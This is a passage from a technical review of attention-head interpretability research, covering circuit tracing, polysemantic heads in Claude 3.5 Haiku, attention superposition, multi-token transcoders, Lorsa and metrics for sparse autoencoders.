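On average, the number of connections per prompt fell by 76% in GPT-2 Small, 58% in Pythia-160M and 97% in Gemma-2 2B. In separate tests using the earlier ACC set-up, the smaller ACC++ circuits overlapped with circuits from previous research about as well as the ACC ones did, so much of what ACC++ leaves out was probably unnecessary. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of using the softmax, because ACC++ also defines its candidate signals more narrowly.

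ACC++ uses recorded activations to calculate the effect of removing signals, without running the model again. Franco and colleagues therefore tested some of the signals in the running model. Removing or strengthening these signals changed task performance more than doing the same to random signals. The interventions hardly changed the residual stream, with a cosine similarity of about 0.99 between the vectors before and after.

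The researchers then compared circuits across prompts. In GPT-2 Small, the circuits fell into two groups, depending on which name came first. In Pythia-160M, they fell into a larger number of smaller groups based on the wording of the sentence.

In GPT-2 Small, the name-mover head 9.9 uses different signals in the two groups. In the prompt "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", four heads mark "Kelly" with a signal described as "second item in a parallel pair", and head 8.6 writes a matching signal at the final "to". Head 9.9 attends to "Kelly" because the two signals match. Through the softmax, the higher score for "Kelly" also lowers the attention weights on "Jack" and all other positions.

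When the correct name comes first, as Justin does in "While Justin and Daniel were working at the house, Daniel gave a snack to", it can't be the second item, so head 9.9 relies on more general signals about parallel or repeated structure.

A language model wrote these descriptions, and Franco and colleagues regard them as suggestive. Ge and colleagues' earlier work with SAE features found a similar difference between the two name orders, which gives the descriptions some support. ACC++ can't trace the signals all the way back, because it can identify an MLP layer as the source of a signal but not what caused the layer to write it.

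## From one prompt to a head's whole behaviour

Most of the explanations so far, including those of Kamath and colleagues, cover one attention score, or one head on one kind of sentence. A description of a head's whole behaviour must hold wherever the head is active, so researchers have to check it on ordinary text.

### How a narrow sample misleads

An explanation based on one kind of text can be convincing but fail on other kinds. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) examined single neurons in BERT, a 2018 language model from Google. Among questions from the website Quora, the sentences that most activated neuron 221 were about what songs mean. In Wikipedia they began with a date, and in novels they described people taking things out of pockets and bags. Across four collections of text, each neuron had 2.5 distinct patterns on average. Random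 directions produced patterns about as often as neurons did, so a clear pattern in the top examples is weak evidence that a unit has a meaning of its own.

Similarly, the name given to an attention head can mislead by describing only part of what the head does. In *Successor Heads*, Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023) identified heads that turn one item in a sequence into the next, such as "Monday" into "Tuesday". They took the clearest example in Pythia-1.4B, a small open model, and removed that head's direct effect on the output in 128 random passages. Where this made the model's predictions worse, continuing a sequence accounted for 38.2% of the increase in loss. The head also completed acronyms, copied earlier tokens and promoted items further along a sequence than the next one. Another 28.7% of the increase fitted none of these categories.

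Studying heads on ordinary text can also improve the explanation of the original task. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku places line breaks in fixed-width text. Some of the heads involved normally attend from one line break to the previous one. On a wider range of text, they sometimes attended instead to the characters "@@", which mark the start of a block in listings of code changes. This suggested a way to disrupt the line-breaking task.

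When the researchers inserted "@@" into a line-breaking prompt without changing the line's length, the heads also attended to it, and the model stopped predicting the line break. They then tried 180 pairs of characters. Most left the line break as the top prediction, and the few that badly disrupted it were mostly related to code. The amount of disruption correlated with how much each pair diverted the heads' attention.

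### A head that matches rhymes

Luger and colleagues built HeadVis to make such checks routine. For any head, the tool shows attention patterns from a large body of text and can run QK attribution on any pair of tokens. They specify in the documentation that the sample should include passages from every level of the head's activity. In their study, they describe four heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku, each harder to explain than the last. Lin and Chanin (2026), in *HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs*, announced public pages for more than 36,000 heads in 37 models.

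The easiest example is an induction head that can match on sound. In one poem, it attends from the end of "gleam" to the line break after "dream". The poem has no earlier "gleam", which ordinary induction would need. The attention score comes mainly from a query feature for an "ea" sound at the end of a line, paired with a key feature for a line break after an "ee" sound.

Luger and colleagues also used OV attribution, which splits a head's output into pairs, each with one feature at the attended token and one in the output. The top pair linked "current token is a line break" to "say a line break". So although this head matches loosely, it copies the attended token literally, as any other induction head does.

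The same head also performs ordinary induction in this poem, attending from the end of "I'm" to the token that followed an earlier "I'm". A full description of the head has to cover both repeated tokens and similar sounds. Other heads in the model match translations, antonyms, the first items of two lists, or "aunt" with "uncle". The usual induction score misses all of these because it counts only identical tokens. The evidence for the rhyming head is an attribution for one pair of tokens, and Luger and colleagues report no intervention on the head.

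### Years that stop at 1986

The second head came from the line-breaking study. It attends from a line break to the previous one and works out the width of the line, with help from heads in the layer before that count characters. On ordinary text, Luger and colleagues found that it does two other things:

- **Years.** The model splits 1776 into the tokens "1" and "776", and the head attends from "776" to "1".
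- **Split words.** The model splits "interpretability" into "interpret" and "ability", and the head attends from the second part to the first.

A head can treat different tokens the same way, so the three behaviours might really be one. To check, Luger and colleagues collected the head's queries, keys and outputs at the token pairs where it had the largest effect. They used principal component analysis to plot each set along the directions in which it varied most. All three plots had separate clusters for years, split words and line breaks. Such a plot can mislead, because the directions with the most variation needn't be the ones that affect attention. But the researchers also found that the three behaviours accounted for most of the examples they looked at, and they are fairly confident that the head is polysemantic.

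When Luger and colleagues tried each year from 1000 to 1999 in a fixed prompt, the head attended strongly from the last three digits to the "1" only for the years 1000 to 1986. QK attribution on individual examples had suggested that the head would do this for every year, because the attribution paired a key feature for the token "1" with a query feature for the particular three digits that followed.

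The attributions were right about the years they covered, but extending them to a rule was a mistake, because a pair involving "776" gives no information about "990". Spot-checking 20 random years from 1000 to 1999 would also miss all 13 exceptions about 77% of the time. Looking at the passages where the head attends most strongly can't reveal such exceptions, since they are cases where it should attend but doesn't. Luger and colleagues don't explain the cut-off, and we can't tell from a single prompt whether it is always 1986.

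### Content marked as relevant

The third head is the answer-selection head that Kamath and colleagues found on the World War II question. None of the ordinary text passages that activate it most is a multiple-choice question. Luger and colleagues got only a vague idea of what it does from its attention patterns, which they say is typical of middle-layer heads. Its queries, keys and outputs also formed one continuous cloud instead of clusters.

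Attributions on other examples were more informative. Besides multiple choice, Luger and colleagues describe a passage about classifying sentiment and a dialogue between two speakers. The active features differed across examples but followed the same pattern. Key-side features represented content that the model had marked as relevant, and query-side features indicated that the model was about to produce content with that mark. The OV circuit always copied the attended token's content.

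To see whether the head itself treats these cases alike, the researchers multiplied the "correct answer" feature by the head's key matrix and looked for other features that ended up pointing in a similar direction. The closest ones also stood for relevant content, in contexts well beyond multiple choice. They had been almost perpendicular in the residual stream. A small example shows how a matrix can do this:

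$$W_K = \begin{bmatrix} 1 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 \end{bmatrix}, \qquad W_K \begin{bmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \\ 0 \end{bmatrix} = W_K \begin{bmatrix} 0 \\ 1 \\ 0 \end{bmatrix} = \begin{bmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{bmatrix}$$

The two features are perpendicular before the multiplication and identical after it, so every query gives them the same score in this head's QK circuit, even though they still differ for the rest of the model. Luger and colleagues found the same convergence on the query side. In the line-width head, by contrast, the features that interacted most strongly with a feature for years were all about years.

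The researchers' best guess is that the answer-selection head has one function, but they aren't fully convinced. They examined only a handful of examples and did not study the head systematically.

### Countries and foreign cities

The fourth head mostly attends between places, along with some people and teams, but the connections looked odd. In a passage about basketball, it attended from "Knicks" to the player Jason Kidd but not from "Nets" to Kidd, although Kidd is better known for playing for the Nets. Luger and colleagues suspected that the head avoids attending between things that belong together. They tried a few sentences they wrote themselves, and the head attended from "Europe" to Zambia, the only country in the list outside Europe.

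For a larger test, they wrote 185 sentences that list five cities and say all five are in one country, though one is foreign. In 98% of the sentences, the country attended more to the foreign city than to any of the other four. If the head's attention did not depend on nationality, this would have happened in about 20%.

The head's weights produce this pattern. Luger and colleagues computed a query for each country and a key for each city, then subtracted the average query from each query and the average key from each key. After this, a country's query and its own cities' keys had an average cosine similarity of −0.47, compared with 0.01 for cities elsewhere. In the residual stream, a country and its own cities have a positive similarity of 0.17, so the head's matrices reverse the sign. Luger and colleagues call this same-set suppression. It resembles the behaviour of the discordance heads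 that attended to "banana" when the colour was wrong.

The pattern was much less clear in ordinary text. Some of the head's strongest examples had nothing to do with places, and others involved places all in the same region. In one of the strangest, 0.87 of the attention from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", went to the word "a" in "we've had a real laugh".

QK attribution helped explain this. The top pair was an Ivory Coast feature at the query and a Zambian feature at the word "a". The passage was about a trip to Zambia and had earlier mentioned Chikumbuso, a Zambian nonprofit. A head in an earlier layer had attended from "a" to that name and written Zambian features at "a". Looking only at the tokens would not have revealed this.

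Luger and colleagues then replaced "Ivory Coast" with other names:

| Name in the passage | Attention to "a" |
|---|---|
| Ivory Coast | 0.87 |
| Zambia | 0.08 |
| Lusaka, the capital of Zambia | 0.10 |
| 51 other African countries (median) | 0.27 |

The low figures for Zambia and Lusaka support same-set suppression. However, 0.27 is far below 0.87, so a mismatch in country doesn't explain most of the attention from "Ivory". The Zambian feature also raised the score for "a", whereas suppression should only lower the scores of things that match. A head that attends to places in general, but less to matching ones, could produce both results, because subtracting the averages would have hidden the general attention to places. Luger and colleagues think they have isolated only part of what the head does with places.

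### Several jobs in one head

A monosemantic head does a single job. Finding one description that fits everything the head does is not enough, because "attends to useful tokens" would fit almost any head. Luger and colleagues suggest a stricter test for a polysemantic head, which is to find weights for several new heads that each have only one of the behaviours and together reproduce the original head's output. The line-width head would need three. Nobody has done this yet, even for such a clear case.

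Unlike a polysemantic neuron, a polysemantic head can perform several functions without any superposition. A head with 64 dimensions can write in up to 64 independent directions. If it writes about years in one direction and line widths in another, a later layer can read either from this head alone.

A neuron always writes in the same direction, and only the amount varies. If it is equally active on academic citations and Korean text, later layers receive the same vector from it in both cases and can only tell the two apart using the outputs of other neurons. Luger and colleagues count this as superposition by definition.

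Under the stricter definition of superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions, polysemantic neurons don't always involve superposition. Suppose citations activate two neurons at strengths 2 and 1, and Korean text activates them at 1 and 2. Both neurons are polysemantic, but there are only two features in two dimensions. Doubling the first activation and subtracting the second gives 3 for citations and 0 for Korean text, so a later layer can separate them perfectly. It needs both neurons, though it might need only one head.

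A head can also have several jobs and take part in superposition, and Luger and colleagues haven't determined whether the line-width head does both. Dividing up each head separately may be enough when there is no superposition, but otherwise the pieces of one job have to be collected from several heads.

### One job of high rank

A head can use many dimensions to do one job. Copying is one operation, but a head that can copy any word needs a high-rank OV circuit because different words have different directions. Similarly, same-set suppression needs enough dimensions in the QK circuit to tell countries apart, even if the rule is always to lower a match's score.

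Jermyn and colleagues proposed a measure of complexity that distinguishes one such job from a collection of small ones. They used it while training a layer of many simple heads to imitate a model's own attention layer. For each head, the cost is

$$\left( \lVert W_{QK} \rVert_* \, \lVert W_{OV} \rVert_* \right)^{\beta}, \qquad \tfrac{1}{2} < \beta < 1$$

where $\lVert \cdot \rVert_*$ is the sum of a matrix's singular values. Take $\beta = 0.75$ and let every non-zero singular value be one. Suppose that a head follows three unrelated rules like "If … then", each with its own match and its own output. Both circuits have rank three, so the head costs $(3 \times 3)^{0.75}$, or about 5.2. Three separate heads of rank one would cost only 1 each.

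Now suppose that a head can make three kinds of match and copy three kinds of content in any combination, as an induction head can. It also costs 5.2, but covering every combination with heads of rank one would take nine of them, at a total cost of 9:

| | One head | Separate rank-one heads |
|---|---|---|
| Three independent rules | 5.2 | 3 |
| Three matches and three contents, in any combination | 5.2 | 9 |

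By this measure, it is therefore better to split the first head and keep the second whole. The answer-selection head would count as a single behaviour if any mark of relevance can lead it to copy any content. Jermyn and colleagues found some readable heads with this approach, but they had trouble training the layer and the results were messy.

They also looked for a natural boundary between narrow and broad behaviours. They trained multi-token transcoders on an 18-layer model and grouped features that relied on the same heads in the same proportions. Each feature can move information in only one direction, so a large group could be one high-rank behaviour that the method split up. Group sizes varied smoothly, whereas many small groups and a few large ones would be expected if small rules and general copying were separate types. Heads may therefore not divide neatly into those with simple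 rules and those with general operations.

High-rank behaviours are also hard to describe. Each feature in a pair can be labelled, but a circuit with dozens of dimensions could match thousands of pairs, and a person has to guess what those pairs have in common. The answer-selection template is one such guess.

### Descriptions that could turn out to be wrong

Luger and colleagues acknowledge that their hypothesis about the answer-selection head isn't precise enough to validate. Almost anything a head attends to is relevant in some sense. The researcher also knows that the head attended to a feature before judging whether that feature marks relevant content, which makes counterexamples hard to recognise. The result also depends on how broad the category is, as it did when Kissane and colleagues classified head 5.10 in GPT-2 Small.

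*Copy Suppression*, a study of head 10.7 in GPT-2 Small, gives a testable description of the head's behaviour. The researchers turned each step of the proposed mechanism, from the earlier layers' prediction to its suppression, into a condition that a case could fail. One condition was that the attended token had to be among the ten tokens the head suppressed most. In a sample from the 5% of cases where the head had the most effect, 80% met all the conditions.

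The researchers also removed everything from the head except the proposed mechanism. They kept its output only from source tokens that the model was already strongly predicting, and only the part that lowered those tokens' own logits. They replaced the rest with averages and measured how far the model's predictions moved, using KL divergence:

$$\text{effect explained} = 1 - \frac{D_{\text{mechanism kept}}}{D_{\text{whole head removed}}}$$

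This is where the study's figure of 76.9% comes from. In the 1% of cases where removing the head did the most damage, the mechanism explained 88.1%. The 76.9% figure also shows how much the mechanism leaves unexplained, which a loose template can't do. Even this description doesn't predict exactly when the head will suppress a token or how strongly.

Rules like those Friedman and colleagues wrote for output features allow a similar check, because they predict where a feature will be active on text that wasn't used to choose the rules. To test the answer-selection head this way, researchers would have to list in advance the features that count as marks of relevance, predict where the head will attend in new passages, and count both the marked tokens it does not attend to and the unmarked tokens it does. Luger and colleagues suggest that a language model could check a written description against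 every example. That would allow a much larger survey, but only if the description is specific enough that an example could contradict it.

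## Features spread over several heads

One attention head can do several jobs. Attention superposition is the hypothesis that a layer carries out more units of attention behaviour than it has heads, with each unit spread over several heads and each head taking part in several units. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses "unit" to mean an operation that attends between certain pairs of tokens and has a readable input and output.

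If the hypothesis is true, explaining a single head's attention score means explaining feature pairs that belong to different units, and no head's pattern shows exactly where any one unit attends.

Features in attention output SAEs often receive contributions from several heads, and dictionaries get worse when each feature may use only one head. These observations support the view that the head is the wrong unit for explaining attention.

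Three heads in one layer each contribute substantially to the feature for questions starting with "Which", so Kissane and colleagues suggested that attention output SAEs could help in studying superposition. But heads can share a feature without superposition. They may duplicate one another, like the backup name-movers in GPT-2 Small, or each do a separate part of a larger task. Many heads often seem to do the same thing on some kinds of text. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) counts this as evidence for superposition, but duplicate heads would also behave this way.

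If attention heads are polysemantic, meaning that a single head performs several unrelated functions, then the head is the wrong unit of analysis even if no feature is spread over several heads.

### Superposition in small models

*An OV-Coherent Toy Model of Attention Head Superposition* describes an early toy example from Anthropic in which one head made a prediction from the current token and a second head cancelled it if the required earlier token was missing. Each head had a clear job, so the researchers decided that the heads were building a complex feature out of simple ones and that the example was not attention head superposition.

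In January 2024 Anthropic described a toy model that came closer. The researchers generated five random units, each with its own attention pattern $A^{(u)}$ and OV circuit $W^{(u)}$, and trained a model to imitate their combined output with only two heads. The model learned a mixing weight $m_{hu}$ for each head and unit, and used the same weights to mix the patterns and the OV circuits. With $X$ for the residual stream at all positions and $m_u$ for the pair of weights that belongs to unit $u$, the two heads together produce

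$$\sum_{u} \sum_{v} (m_u \cdot m_v)\; A^{(u)} X\, W^{(v)\top}$$

Only the terms with $u = v$ are wanted. In every other term, one unit's attention pattern moves what another unit should copy. If the five pairs of weights form a pentagon, the unwanted terms interfere with the wanted ones just as features arranged in a pentagon interfere with each other.

The trained weights formed a pattern much like those in Elhage, Hume and colleagues' toy model of features. This generally happened only if the OV circuits were sparse, with most entries at zero. That makes sense because a sparse circuit confines each stray term to a few coordinates of the output, instead of spreading it over all of them as a dense circuit does.

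The toy model leaves out a large part of the problem because it is given the five correct patterns and only has to mix them. A real head has to compute its pattern from its own queries and keys, and the softmax restricts that pattern to positive weights that sum to one.

*In-Context Linear Regression Demystified* (2025) studied small networks with softmax attention trained on several regression tasks at once. When a network had two heads for every task, each task got its own pair, but when it had three heads for two tasks, all three heads worked on both. So superposition can arise in trained attention, at least when a network has a fixed set of tasks and too few heads to give each one its own pair.

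*Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025) gives what it calls preliminary evidence from a small transformer. All the heads in the model's second layer had similar attention patterns on average, and their attention to the correct token levelled off at about 0.8. But on individual sequences their patterns could differ a lot, and their effects were not simply additive. The paper suggests superposition as the reason.

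### Multi-token transcoders

To look for superposition in a language model, Jermyn and colleagues needed a dictionary whose features could draw on several heads. Their multi-token transcoder predicts an attention layer's output from its input in three steps:

1. An encoder reads the residual stream at each source token and computes how active each feature is there, $a_u(x_j)$, much as an SAE would.
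2. Each feature has its own attention pattern, a learned mix of the patterns of the layer's heads. The pattern moves the feature's activations to later tokens.
3. A decoder at the destination writes each feature's direction $d_u$ in proportion to the activation that arrived.

Leaving out constants, the prediction at position $i$ is

$$\hat{y}_i = \sum_u d_u \sum_{j \le i} P^{(u)}_{ij}\, a_u(x_j), \qquad P^{(u)}_{ij} = \sum_h c_{u,h}\, A^{(h)}_{ij}$$

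The mix weights $c_{u,h}$ resemble the head loadings in Kamath and colleagues' graphs, but they are the same for every prompt. The mix can also include a pattern in which every token attends only to itself. This lets a feature represent MLP computation, which matters when the transcoder predicts the residual stream after the whole layer.

A mix can attend where no single head does. Suppose two heads divide their attention among three tokens like this:

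| | Token A | Token B | Token C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Head 2 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Head 1 minus head 2 | 0.4 | 0 | −0.4 |

Neither head singles out A. Their difference does, provided that the feature is inactive at C, so that the −0.4 has nothing to multiply.

Jermyn and colleagues trained these transcoders with 100,000 features on an 18-layer model. Many features had interpretable patterns. One attends to surprising items, such as an occasional 2 in a list of 1s or the place where repetitive code first breaks its pattern. Another follows negative sentiment that is about to be negated, and its output changes sign when the reversal comes. Induction features relied mainly on heads already known to perform induction. Many features combined positive attention to the current token with negative attention to the previous one, and the team doesn't know why.

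They then trained a version in which each feature could use only one head. It usually needed 2 to 4 times as many active features (L0) to reach the same error. Its features also looked worse and attended much more often between tokens that seemed unrelated.

The team took this as moderate evidence for superposition, but duplication could explain part of it. Suppose two induction heads copy the same content in the same direction, but one attends only after long matches and the other after short ones, as GPT-2 Small's heads 5.1 and 5.5 roughly do. One mixed feature can cover both heads, while the restricted dictionary needs a feature for each. L0 then doubles even though each head is interpretable by itself. The unrelated tokens also have a simpler explanation, because a feature tied to a polysemantic head inherits the attention that serves the head's other functions.

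The transcoder takes its attention patterns from the model's heads, so it can show that a feature moved from one token to another but not why the heads attended to the source token.

### Whether "where" and "what" go together

QK and OV circuits have separate weights, but a unit may still tie particular content to particular positions. If it doesn't, researchers could find the content with an ordinary SAE and the positions from the heads without losing anything. A multi-token transcoder learns content and positions together, so Jermyn and colleagues compared it with methods that don't.

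In one comparison, each SAE feature was moved through the head that carried it most in the given text. The transcoder's features looked slightly cleaner. The comparison was uneven because the SAE features could use a different head in each text, but only one at a time.

The other version used an encoder trained purely as an SAE, with a second decoder that moved its features through one head each. The encoder wasn't trained on this second task, so its features couldn't adapt to how information moves. This version did slightly better than an ordinary single-head transcoder when L0 was low and the error was high, but about as well or substantially worse elsewhere. Its features were much harder to interpret, and often attended broadly or mixed several meanings.

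Jermyn and colleagues conclude that where attention reads from and what it moves are probably linked. Their second comparison, between an SAE and a transcoder, has another possible explanation. An SAE has to represent everything in the residual stream, including information that the attention layer never moves. A transcoder can ignore that information, which would give it an advantage even if the link didn't exist.

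### Two layers at once

A unit might also be spread over heads in different layers. To test this, Jermyn and colleagues trained SAEs on value vectors, which heads compute at each source token before attention moves information between tokens. They chose layers 4 and 10, which had the clearest induction heads in the 18-layer model. They trained one SAE on each layer's values and one on both layers' values concatenated.

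The joint SAE reached the same error as the two separate SAEs with about half their combined L0. The team calls this significant evidence for representations that span layers.

The halving may be due more to the residual stream than to attention. The layers between 4 and 10 usually don't remove what the stream contains at layer 4. If heads in both layers read the same feature, separate SAEs represent it twice, while a joint SAE represents it once. Value vectors contain no attention patterns, so the result can't show that the heads in the two layers attend together as part of one unit.

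The way the team combined the errors may also have widened the gap. They added the normalised errors of the two separate SAEs and divided by $\sqrt{2}$. If "normalised" has its usual meaning of error as a share of total variation, and the two layers vary equally, the sum should be divided by 2 to give the average. Dividing by $\sqrt{2}$ instead makes the separate SAEs' combined error about 41% larger.

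### Lorsa

Low-rank sparse attention, or Lorsa, replaces an attention layer with thousands of very small heads. He and colleagues train it to predict the layer's output from its input, with squared error as the loss. Unlike a multi-token transcoder, it learns its own attention patterns. The documentation, OpenMOSS's *Low-Rank Sparse Attention (Lorsa)*, sets out the computation in these steps, with "unit" here standing for one small head:

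1. Each group of units shares one set of query and key weights. These produce an attention pattern $A^{(g)}$ in the ordinary way, with a softmax.
2. Each unit reads a single number from every source token, $v_j = w_v \cdot x_j$.
3. The shared pattern moves those numbers, which gives the unit's activation at the destination, $z_i = \sum_{j \le i} A^{(g)}_{ij} v_j$.
4. Only the $K$ units with the largest activations at each position stay on. The rest become zero.
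5. Each remaining unit adds $z_i\, w_o$ to the output, so it can write in only one direction.

The published experiments used these sizes for each layer:

| | Pythia-160M | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Original heads | 12 | 32 |
| Lorsa units | about 6,000 | about 32,000 |
| Sets of query-key weights | 96 | 256 |
| Units sharing each set | 64 | 128 |
| Units active per token | 64 | 128 |
| Parameters, original layer | 2.25 million | 64 million |
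| Parameters, Lorsa | 18 million | 512 million |

Sharing keeps these numbers manageable. He et al. wanted the query-key circuits to be one-dimensional too, but performance fell sharply when those circuits had fewer dimensions than the original heads. They suggest that a unit may need several dimensions to determine where it attends.

Lorsa left 11.3% of the variance in the layer's output unexplained when its query-key weights were trained from a random start, and 12.4% when they were fixed to those of the original heads. The gap bears on superposition because it suggests that Lorsa learns some patterns that no original head has. But fixing the weights ties every unit to one original head's pattern, much as in Jermyn and colleagues' single-head transcoders, and this raised the unexplained variance by only about one percentage point. The result isn't directly comparable with theirs, since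 the Lorsa test holds the number of active units constant and theirs holds the error constant.

### What Lorsa units do

To compare Lorsa with SAEs of the same size, He and colleagues had GPT-4o describe units and features in Pythia-160M and then predict their behaviour from the descriptions. They made 24 comparisons, scoring both activations and source tokens in each of the 12 layers. Lorsa scored significantly higher in 6, the SAE scored significantly higher in 3, and the other 15 showed no significant difference. The two methods are roughly equal in readability, although chance would produce only about one significant difference at the 5% level they used. The test doesn't measure whether the units or features match the parts that the model uses.

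Some units are narrower versions of known heads, such as induction for surnames, induction in Italian and the completion of abbreviations in brackets. Others in Llama-3.1-8B attend from every later token back to words on one theme, such as the presidency. In the ICLR 2026 version of the paper, He and colleagues also describe induction units that match characters instead of whole tokens.

The most detailed example is arithmetic in Llama-3.1-8B. On the prompt "36+62=", three units carry information about each number to the last position. The researchers worked out what each unit responds to by running it on a grid of 100 × 100 possible sums:

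| Units that attend to 36 respond to | Units that attend to 62 respond to |
|---|---|
| numbers from 27 to 43 | numbers from 55 to 99 |
| last digits 4, 5 and 6 | numbers from 38 to 63 |
| last digits 6, 7 and 8 | last digit 2 |

Only 36 meets all three conditions on the left, and only 62 meets all three on the right. The labels apply to addition. In subtraction, for example, the unit for a last digit of 2 responds to the smaller of the two numbers, whether it comes first or second. SAE features in the same model follow very similar rules, so finding them didn't require Lorsa.

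### How many original heads a unit uses

He and colleagues say in their main text that about 25% of Lorsa units are spread over several original heads. Their appendix puts the share at about half for Pythia-160M, with a quarter of the units coming mainly from two heads, an eighth from three and an eighth from more than three. The 25% may refer only to units that draw on three or more heads.

To get these figures, they expressed each original head's output as a combination of the outputs of all the Lorsa units in the layer. They then counted how many heads were needed to account for 90% of each unit's output. A unit that gets 85% of its output from one head and 15% from another therefore counts as spread over two. The contributions are averages over more than a million tokens, so a unit that uses one head in some texts and a different head in others counts as spread, even if the heads never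 work together.

Lorsa is trained only to match the sum of the heads' outputs, so nothing in its training stops it from merging heads into one unit when that lowers the error. One unit performs induction for the word "you" and draws almost equally on two heads, 5.0 and 5.7. Each is an induction head on its own, so this unit could be a case of duplication.

### Complete replacement models

OpenMOSS's graphs of Qwen3-1.7B come from a complete replacement model, which uses transcoders in place of the MLP layers and Lorsa in place of the attention layers. Lin, Chanin and Hanna announced the graphs in April 2026 in *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers*. The Lorsa dictionaries shown on Neuronpedia have about 16,000 units per layer, with 64 active per token.

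In these graphs, each Lorsa unit is a node alongside the transcoder features. Selecting a unit shows which source tokens its activation came from. It also shows a QK attribution, which lists the individual features and the pairs of query and key features that contributed most to the unit's attention score. The graph can therefore show what a unit moved and help explain where it attended.

The explanation applies to Lorsa's own attention pattern, which need not match that of any original head. Lorsa could produce the right output by attending to a different token, such as a later one that already holds a copy of the same information. OpenMOSS recommends starting training from the original heads' weights, which may keep the patterns closer. To confirm an explanation, researchers would still have to change the same features in the original model's heads, as Kamath and colleagues did in Claude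 3.5 Haiku.

Another problem is that all the units in a group share query-key weights, so they have the same attention score and the same QK attribution. Some of the pairs listed for a unit may therefore matter only to others in its group. He and colleagues report groups whose units have no clear connection in meaning, and acknowledge that sharing weights raises doubts about whether units can be understood independently. In the example settings in OpenMOSS's documentation, about 65,000 units share 16 sets of query-key weights, or roughly 4,000 units per set.

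### Copying in one-dimensional pieces

Like attention output SAEs, Lorsa and multi-token transcoders split copying across features, because each feature can write in only one direction. Luger and colleagues object that operations such as copying or continuing a sequence may each be better understood as a single high-rank behaviour.

The units that He and colleagues list include separate induction units for "ve", surnames, abbreviations, and words after "and" or "with". Jermyn and colleagues also found several induction features with nearly identical mixes of heads.

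The objection affects the case for superposition as well as the readability of the results. A single head that copies any word could account for thousands of dictionary units without sharing its job with another head. Even a dictionary with 500 times as many units as the layer has heads is therefore weak evidence that the layer does far more than its heads could do separately, unless researchers first group the units that belong to the same operation.

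An obvious first step is to group pieces that share an attention pattern. This works for Jermyn and colleagues' induction features, which form tight clusters, but less well in Lorsa, where units with the same pattern don't always belong together.

### Splitting the weights instead

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, break up a model's weights instead of its activations. They write each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces, each of which reads one direction and writes one direction:

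$$W \approx \sum_c U_c V_c^\top$$

The method splits the model's weights into pieces, trained so that only a few matter on any input. The model's output must stay nearly the same when the other pieces are removed, even in combinations chosen to change it as much as possible. Because the method treats the query weights of all the heads in a layer as one matrix, a single piece can feed several heads. The attention pieces typically did so in the language model studied, which has four layers and 67 million parameters.

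Bushnaq and colleagues' clearest example is attention to the previous token. One head in layer 1 specialises in it, but others in the layer also attend to that token substantially. A single pair of pieces, one for queries and one for keys, favours nearby tokens in most of these heads. When the researchers removed the query piece, attention to recent tokens dropped sharply in every head that had attended to them. Removing any other query piece had no visible effect on this behaviour.

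The same query piece also interacts with a key piece for punctuation, brackets and line breaks. This pair draws attention to the last boundary in the text, again in most of the layer's heads but over different distances. Each head therefore takes part in both behaviours, which meets the definition of attention superposition at the start of this section, in a real but small language model.

This is a mild form of spreading, however. The query piece is active on about 97% of tokens, so it works almost like a constant that several heads read. A plot of average attention shows the preference for recent tokens in each head separately. The heads also seem to read mostly different parts of the previous token, which weakly suggests that they split up information that is too much for one head to carry. Heads that split information this way are cooperating, but what they do can be seen without combining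 them.

### What would count as a confirmed case

In May 2026 Luger and colleagues wrote that they suspect some attention features are spread over several heads but have "no confirmed example" in a real language model. Several of them had also worked on the 2025 update by Jermyn and colleagues, which reported significant evidence of superposition. The two positions are compatible because a dictionary can do better on average with mixed heads even if no one has confirmed an individual case.

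They would accept a behaviour that is hard to interpret in any one head but becomes clear when several heads are viewed together. The heads that place line breaks in Claude 3.5 Haiku don't qualify because each makes sense on its own, even though together they do something complex. The same is true of the "you" unit and the previous-token behaviour.

Researchers could distinguish such a case from duplication by removing one head. If the two heads duplicate each other, the remaining head still moves the right information from the right token, only more weakly. In the earlier example with tokens A, B and C, head 1 alone would also move the feature from B whenever it is active there, because only head 2 cancels that mistake. Removing head 2 should therefore produce this specific error, which researchers could predict from the learned mix and then look for in the original model.

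Luger and colleagues also describe a case that would be harder to find. Several heads might each have a clear function in the texts where they are most active, while another behaviour exists only in their weak activity on other texts. Looking at each head's strongest examples would not reveal that behaviour.

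## How much the features leave unexplained

Each way of explaining attention with features leaves something out, but in a different place. A figure such as "80% explained" therefore means different things for different methods:

| Method | What the features account for | Where the rest goes |
|---|---|---|
| Attention output SAE | the vector that a layer's heads write | an error vector |
| Direct feature attribution | one feature's activation, with attention fixed | nowhere, because the sum covers only what the dictionary found |
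| QK attribution | one attention score | error terms in the sum |
| Contrastive covariance | the part of a score due to a chosen property | a remainder, which may contain other readable properties |
| Masked feature pairs | a whole attention pattern | the gap between the real and reconstructed patterns |

### What loss recovered hides

In the earlier example of loss recovered, the SAE scored 80% while raising the model's loss from 3.00 to 3.10. The same increase of 0.10 can give very different scores, depending on how much harm zeros would do in place of the reconstruction:

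| Loss with zeros | Loss with the SAE | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|
| 3.12 | 3.10 | 17% |
| 3.50 | 3.10 | 80% |
| 8.00 | 3.10 | 98% |

The score therefore overstates a dictionary's quality most when removing the activations would greatly increase the loss. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) reports that an SAE on GPT-4 recovered 98.2% of the loss, but with it in place the model did only as well as one trained with about 10% of GPT-4's compute.

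The raw increase in loss, which Lieberum and colleagues use as their main measure, has the opposite weakness. If removing an attention layer raises the loss by only 0.05, even a dictionary that outputs only zeros looks nearly harmless. They note that researchers have not agreed on a reliable measure of SAE quality. Reporting the loss with zeros as well as the loss with the SAE would at least let readers calculate both figures.

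The percentage recovered also depends on the baseline. Replacing activations with their average usually raises the loss less than replacing them with zeros. If the average raised the loss to 3.25 in the first example, the same SAE would recover 60% instead of 80%.

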